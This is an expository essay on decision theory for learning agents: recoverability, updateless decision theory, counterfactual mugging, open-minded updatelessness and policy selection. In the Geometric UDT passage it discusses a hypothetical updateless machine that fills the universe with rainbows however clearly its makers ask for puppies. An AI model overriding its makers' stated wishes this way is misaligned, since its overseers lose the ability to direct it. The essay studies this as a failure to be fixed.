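Regret compares the agent with one that never made a fatal mistake, so it includes the loss. After such a mistake, regret grows by the same amount every day, and no method is guaranteed to prevent this in every possible world. Leike and colleagues therefore assume *recoverability*. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy up to some date and then switches to the best one. The world is recoverable if, as that date gets later, the agent's prospects after the switch approach what they would have been without the bad start. Under this assumption and some mild conditions on discounting, they prove that the average regret per step of Thompson sampling goes to zero, though they can't say how quickly.

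Whether it is sensible to commit in order to learn depends largely on whether one can recover from a wrong choice, unlike in Arrow and Fisher's case, where the choice is irreversible. A forager who risks only a wasted day should try the berries if they have at least a 9 per cent chance of being good. If bad berries are deadly, trying them is worth 10 times the probability that they are good. The roots are worth 5, so that probability must exceed 50 per cent. It must be higher still if the forager can wait and see whether other people eat the berries safely.

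## Choosing a policy before the evidence and keeping it afterwards

An agent that samples a hypothesis drops it when the evidence turns against it. An agent that decision theorists call *updateless* instead compares complete policies once, using its prior, and follows the best one from then on. It can still respond to evidence, because a policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. But unlike an ordinary *updating* agent, it never uses its posterior weights to re-evaluate policies. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, credits the idea to Wei Dai.

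### When the two methods agree

For most decisions the choice of method makes no difference. Let P(o) be the prior probability that the agent observes o, and let U(o, π) be the average result of policy π when it does. Before any evidence, the value of the policy is

V(w, π) = Σₒ P(o) U(o, π).

Write π(o) for the action that the policy prescribes after o. Suppose that the result after o depends only on this action, and that the policy doesn't affect the probability of each observation. The value is then

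Σₒ P(o) U(o, π(o)).

Each action appears in only one term, so the agent can maximise the sum by finding the best action for each observation separately. The factor P(o) changes the size of a term but not which action is best. An updating agent also maximises U(o, a) after observing o, because U(o, a) is the expected utility of action a under the posterior.

The rescuers who listen twice at the mine are in this position. They save 9.28 miners on average whether they choose a plan beforehand or decide after the reports, because once the rescuers have heard knocking, what they would have done after silence can't affect the miners. In a series of decisions, early actions can change later observations, but the two approaches still agree, by backward induction, as long as each action affects only what follows it.

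The methods can disagree when the result after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), an updateless agent acts as if it had updated when its choice in one branch (one possible course of events) has a negligible effect on the results in other branches and on the probability of each branch.

The updateless agent also has to compare whole policies, not single actions. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it chooses one press at a time and expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red. By comparing whole policies, it can see that pressing green both times is best. Dai's original version chose single actions,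 a fault he corrected in 2010.

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known disagreement comes from Vladimir Nesov's puzzle *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that predicts people's choices perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement when Omega arrives, reports that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money.

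| Policy | Result after tails | Result after heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result after heads depends on the action after tails, so the agent can't maximise the two terms separately. Paying is the best policy under the prior weights but a sure loss of $100 under the posterior weights. The central bank that feared the Keynesian models was hedging against hypotheses that might still have been true, whereas an agent that pays Omega is still giving weight to a hypothesis that the evidence has refuted.

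Nesov rules out the obvious loopholes. Omega will never return, so the agent can't be building a reputation. The coin is deterministic, so an agent that believes in parallel worlds can't suppose that half of those worlds contain a richer copy of itself.

A perfect predictor isn't essential. LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a card game from Scott Garrabrant in which a player draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it. An opponent who understands how the player thinks then states a probability p that the card is high, and the player loses p² dollars. Showing a low card reduces the loss to zero. But if the player always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high and costs a dollar, so the average loss is 50 cents. Always hiding the card costs only 25 cents. A player holding a low card should therefore keep it hidden, even though showing it would save 25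 cents in that round.

How much evidence an updateless agent should use depends on what the predictor takes into account. Demski and colleagues consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally probable, and let the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. The payment is $10 and the prize is $100. In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing the same practice tosses. The agent should therefore use them and pay only if the probability of tails is below 10/11. If ten practice tosses all land tails, that probability is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. In the other version, the chance of getting the prize depends on how often the agent would pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay regardless of what it saw.

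### Whether to pay

Anyone who knew about the toss beforehand would want to commit to paying. Nesov mentions a contract with a third party that costs the agent $1,000 if it refuses to pay. An agent that chooses its policy using the prior gets the same benefit without a contract.

Demski and colleagues turn this into a short proof that such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite its own decision rule. For any policy that includes a rewrite, some other policy leads to the same outward behaviour without one. If results depend only on behaviour, the two policies are equally good. By contrast, an updating agent that learned of Omega's game in advance would want to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with the proof, because a single calculation settles every action at the start and the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't yet predict.

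Another argument uses a symmetric game. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and adds $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays is certain to gain $9,900. An agent that considers only its own branch sees no benefit in paying, so it gets nothing. This doesn't settle Nesov's case, because someone could pay in the symmetric game for the certain $9,900 and still refuse in the original, where a person who sees tails never gets anything back.

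The argument for refusing is that the coin has landed and paying now makes nothing better. A planner can hold this view without being inconsistent. In a comment on an essay by Martín Soto, Sylvester Kollin points to *sophisticated choice*, a standard theory in philosophy in which people predict what they will later want to do and make only plans they will carry out. A sophisticated chooser expects to refuse and later does so. Dai replies that such a person would still make themselves someone who pays, if they could do so before the toss.

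*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the issue as one of cooperating with one's past self, and treats such cooperation as separate from decision theory. This makes paying look less strange, since people do keep promises they would gain by breaking. But Nesov's agent made no promise, so its past self can only complain that the agent isn't doing what it would have promised.

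A reader of Nesov's post offers a more familiar case. Two lottery tickets are left at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Most people would probably pay him. Other readers object that Bob is a friend who may do similar favours again, and that he might have handed over the winnings anyway. Nesov's puzzle has neither feature, so the intuition that you should pay Bob only weakly supports paying Omega.

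Another reader objects that the opposite policy might be rewarded, and imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet one of the two, paying is worth $4,950 times the probability of Omega, and refusing is worth $10,000 times the probability of No-mega. Paying is then better only if No-mega is less than about half as probable as Omega. Defenders can answer that a being who rewards payers for no reason is as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel. But the case for paying still depends heavily on the prior, including the probabilities it assigns to beings the agent will never meet.

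### Paying again for the same toss

Abram Demski, the first author of *Understanding Trust*, has asked what the agent should do if Omega comes back every week forever, each time asking for another $100 and explaining that it is still using the original toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in every week that the agent would have paid.

The calculation from the prior is the same each time, so an updateless agent pays every week. After a hundred weeks it has spent $10,000 and received nothing. If the coin were tossed again each week, an agent that paid would by then be $495,000 ahead on average and almost certain to have made a profit. But there is only one toss, so the profit exists only in a world that didn't happen. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would eventually feel foolish if they kept paying, and asks whether they are wasting money on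 a world that isn't real. In a harsher version, Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin, which makes the other outcome mathematically impossible.

The repeated game makes the policy's cost more vivid but adds little to the argument. One reader pointed out that the game is equivalent to a single toss with a recurring payment. If money keeps its value, a person who accepts the reasoning once has no new reason to reject it in week 100. Demski later conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already share the intuition.

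A stronger objection is that an updateless agent can keep acting on a hypothesis after the evidence has made it very unlikely. Suppose an agent's prior gives equal probability to living on Earth, where it will face Omega's game, and living in a world ruled by lizards. The lizards reward any agent that would have updated and refused Omega on Earth. If they pay more than $4,950, the updateless agent refuses Omega, even after years of evidence that it lives on Earth. An updating agent with the same prior would soon give the lizard world too little probability to affect its decisions.

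Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors could trap an updating agent too, but only because the agent never saw evidence against the dogma. An updateless agent can see conclusive evidence against a world and still choose actions for their effects in that world. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar surroundings, and a broad prior contains a great many such worlds. Demski accepts that their effects may partly cancel, since some worlds reward actions that others punish, but he doubts that they cancel exactly.

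A defender of full updatelessness can say that the prior is the agent's best description of reality, so the agent has no better standard for calling the lizards a mistake. Demski answers that an agent can expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones without knowing what they will be. An ideal agent could allow for this by including every possible later state of belief in its policy, but those states may be too large and numerous for a real agent to represent.

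### Revising the prior without updating on everything

*Open-minded updatelessness* lets an agent change the probabilities it uses to choose a policy without fully updating on the evidence. Demski's version requires the agent to act on each piece of evidence eventually, but allows a long delay. For example, an agent might choose its policy every week using the beliefs it held a year earlier. If Omega uses the same coin toss every week, this agent pays $5,200 over a year and then stops. If Omega makes a fresh toss every week, the agent can go on paying, because its year-old beliefs never include the latest result.

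The delay makes the agent's choices inconsistent. Before the single toss, the agent would prefer to commit to paying forever, because each further week is worth another $4,950 on average. Demski accepts that the agent gives something up by its prior's standards, but denies that it should defer that much to a crude early prior.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider possibilities that the agent hadn't thought of when it chose its policy. They worry that an AI system rushing to commit before its rivals would overlook something important. In their example, Alice and another driver speed towards each other. The other driver moves first, having predicted perfectly how Alice would respond to each move. Alice loses nothing if only the other driver swerves, 1 if only she swerves, and 10 if they crash. A policy of never swerving seems ideal, because the other driver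 will foresee it and swerve.

Suppose the other car keeps coming, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. A closed-minded agent ignores the thought and sticks to its policy. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy drivers at the start. If that probability is p, never swerving has an average loss of 10p, and being willing to swerve has a loss of 1. If Alice decides that p should have been 0.5, she swerves. If she decides it should have been 0.05, she keeps going, even though the approaching car is strong evidence that this driver is crazy and that she is about to crash. An updating agent would swerve in both cases.

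Other people can also exploit open-mindedness. A sane driver who knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers can keep going to put the idea into her head. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both optimal under the revised prior and safe from such manipulation. They would rather accept the manipulation than stick to a policy that made sense only because they had overlooked something.

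In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski proposes bargaining as another way to stop one hypothesis from overriding the evidence. A machine has to fill the universe with either puppies or rainbows, and gives equal probability to its makers valuing one or the other. It will soon be able to find out which. If the makers care only about what happens in the actual world, the updateless policy is to find out and obey, as anyone would hope. But suppose they care just as much about what the machine would have done if their values had been different. Puppies are harder to make, so a world full of them is worth 90 to people who value puppies, while a world full of rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows. The policies then have these values:

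| Policy | If the makers value puppies | If they value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Find out and obey | 90 | 100 | 95 |

The updateless machine always makes rainbows, however clearly its makers ask for puppies. Demski would treat the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. The machine would guarantee each hypothesis at least what it would get from an updating agent, and choose the policy with the greatest product of gains above that level. In this case neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the machine finds out what its makers want and obeys.

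One critic replies that if the makers care equally about both worlds, rainbows are the right answer because they are easier to make. Demski responds that the makers have only one set of true values, and that if they value puppies, a universe of rainbows is a catastrophe the machine could have avoided.

Bargaining does badly in the puzzle that motivated updatelessness. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, agreeing to pay can only lose money under tails, so bargaining rules it out. If the agent groups both outcomes into a single hypothesis about a fair coin, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under that hypothesis, and the agent pays. The result depends on how the agent divides up its prior, much as the result of My Favourite Theory depended on how a person counted moral theories.

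### Commitment against learning

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto argues that no such compromise can remove the conflict. An agent whose action depends on a piece of information can respond well when that information matters, but others who foresee the response can exploit it. A driver who swerves whenever the other driver keeps going never crashes, but loses to anyone who can predict the swerve. Ignoring the other driver's choice prevents this but risks a crash.

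Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the conflict by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision is itself an action. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can exploit it in the same way. Otherwise, the agent has fixed its policy in advance and is updateless after all. Adding a further decision about how to make this one would raise the same conflict again.

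When two agents try to commit before learning about each other, they may commit far too soon. Each may fear that even thinking about the other's likely strategy will weaken its resolve. In a game of Chicken, if both vaguely hope that the other will swerve, both commit to going straight and they crash. Soto compares full updatelessness to a very risky bet on the prior. It does well where the prior was right, but agents that keep updating may last longer, unless others exploit them first.

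Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early work on decision theory prompted Dai's, objects that updatelessness does not involve fear of information. An updateless agent can learn anything safely because it reacts to each fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees and says the conflict is over which actions should depend on which facts. An agent has to decide this using its prior, and agents with different priors may make incompatible decisions.

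Another reader suggests that an agent should be updateless about what it observes, such as a coin flip, but update on anything it calculates, such as a digit of π. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, but it loses money if Omega uses a digit instead of a coin. Soto doubts that observation and calculation can be sharply separated, and points out that agents who ignore the distinction may still gain an advantage over those who respect it.

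Soto argues convincingly against a universal rule but doesn't show that the conflict is serious in practice. Soto also allows that agents may discover that learning about most subjects is safe. Demski adds that an agent facing many offers can commit on some and learn from others. But the agent can't do both on a single offer, because its action either depends on the information or doesn't.

### Choosing a rule early and learning later

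An agent could also use its early, limited beliefs to choose a rule for acting on later knowledge. Demski develops this idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs a *logical inductor*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. After a short run, the agent compares rules that map later beliefs to actions. It picks the rule with the highest expected utility according to its early beliefs, runs the inductor for longer, and then applies the rule to the updated beliefs. The agent therefore benefits from the longer run, but uses the extra knowledge only in ways that looked good beforehand.

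Suppose that Omega's game depends on a remote digit of π. Paying is the better rule if the agent gives the favourable outcome a probability above 1/101. Three stages of belief might look like this:

| When the agent chooses its rule | Probability of the favourable digit | Value of paying | Rule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before its beliefs make much sense | 0.5% | −$49.50 | Refuse |
| After it has learned how such digits usually behave | 50% | $4,950 | Pay |
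| After it has calculated the digit | 0% | −$100 | Refuse |

An agent that chooses its policy too late already knows the fact it needed to ignore, while one that chooses too early relies on beliefs that are close to arbitrary. Here, choosing too early only makes the agent miss a good bet, but it could equally lead the agent to adopt a disastrous rule for the sake of something like the lizards.

The middle stage also helps against a predictor that can't think for as long as the agent. Suppose the predictor puts a large sum in a box only if it expects the agent to take just that box and not the smaller sum beside it. By the time the agent acts, it can work out whether the box is full, and taking both sums then looks better. If the agent instead chooses its rule at a stage the predictor can reproduce, the predictor will foresee the rule. The agent then does best with a rule that leaves the smaller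 sum, because the predictor will have filled the box.

Demski calls the method a dirty trick, because it gives no principled way to decide when to choose. Choosing earlier lets the agent accept more of Omega's offers, including ones based on digits that are easy to calculate, but the agent then takes longer to arrive at sensible rules. Splitting the choice into several stages doesn't remove the problem. Each stage can correct some of the previous stage's mistakes, but the first stage still determines how much the later ones may correct.

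Even a well-timed choice of policy fails in one of Demski's cases. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment, but does nothing if the agent crosses because crossing seems best. Demski sketches a proof that the agent will eventually conclude that crossing is always bad, and will then avoid a bridge it could have crossed safely. Choosing the policy earlier only postpones this. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and one reader doubts that it works.

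The best time to choose also depends on which offers the agent will meet. If predictors mostly use digits that take years to calculate, the agent can safely think for months before settling on a rule, but a few minutes may be too long if the digits are easy to calculate. An agent could learn from experience which kind is common, but it would have to decide how far to trust that experience before knowing whether a predictor was already taking its answer into account.
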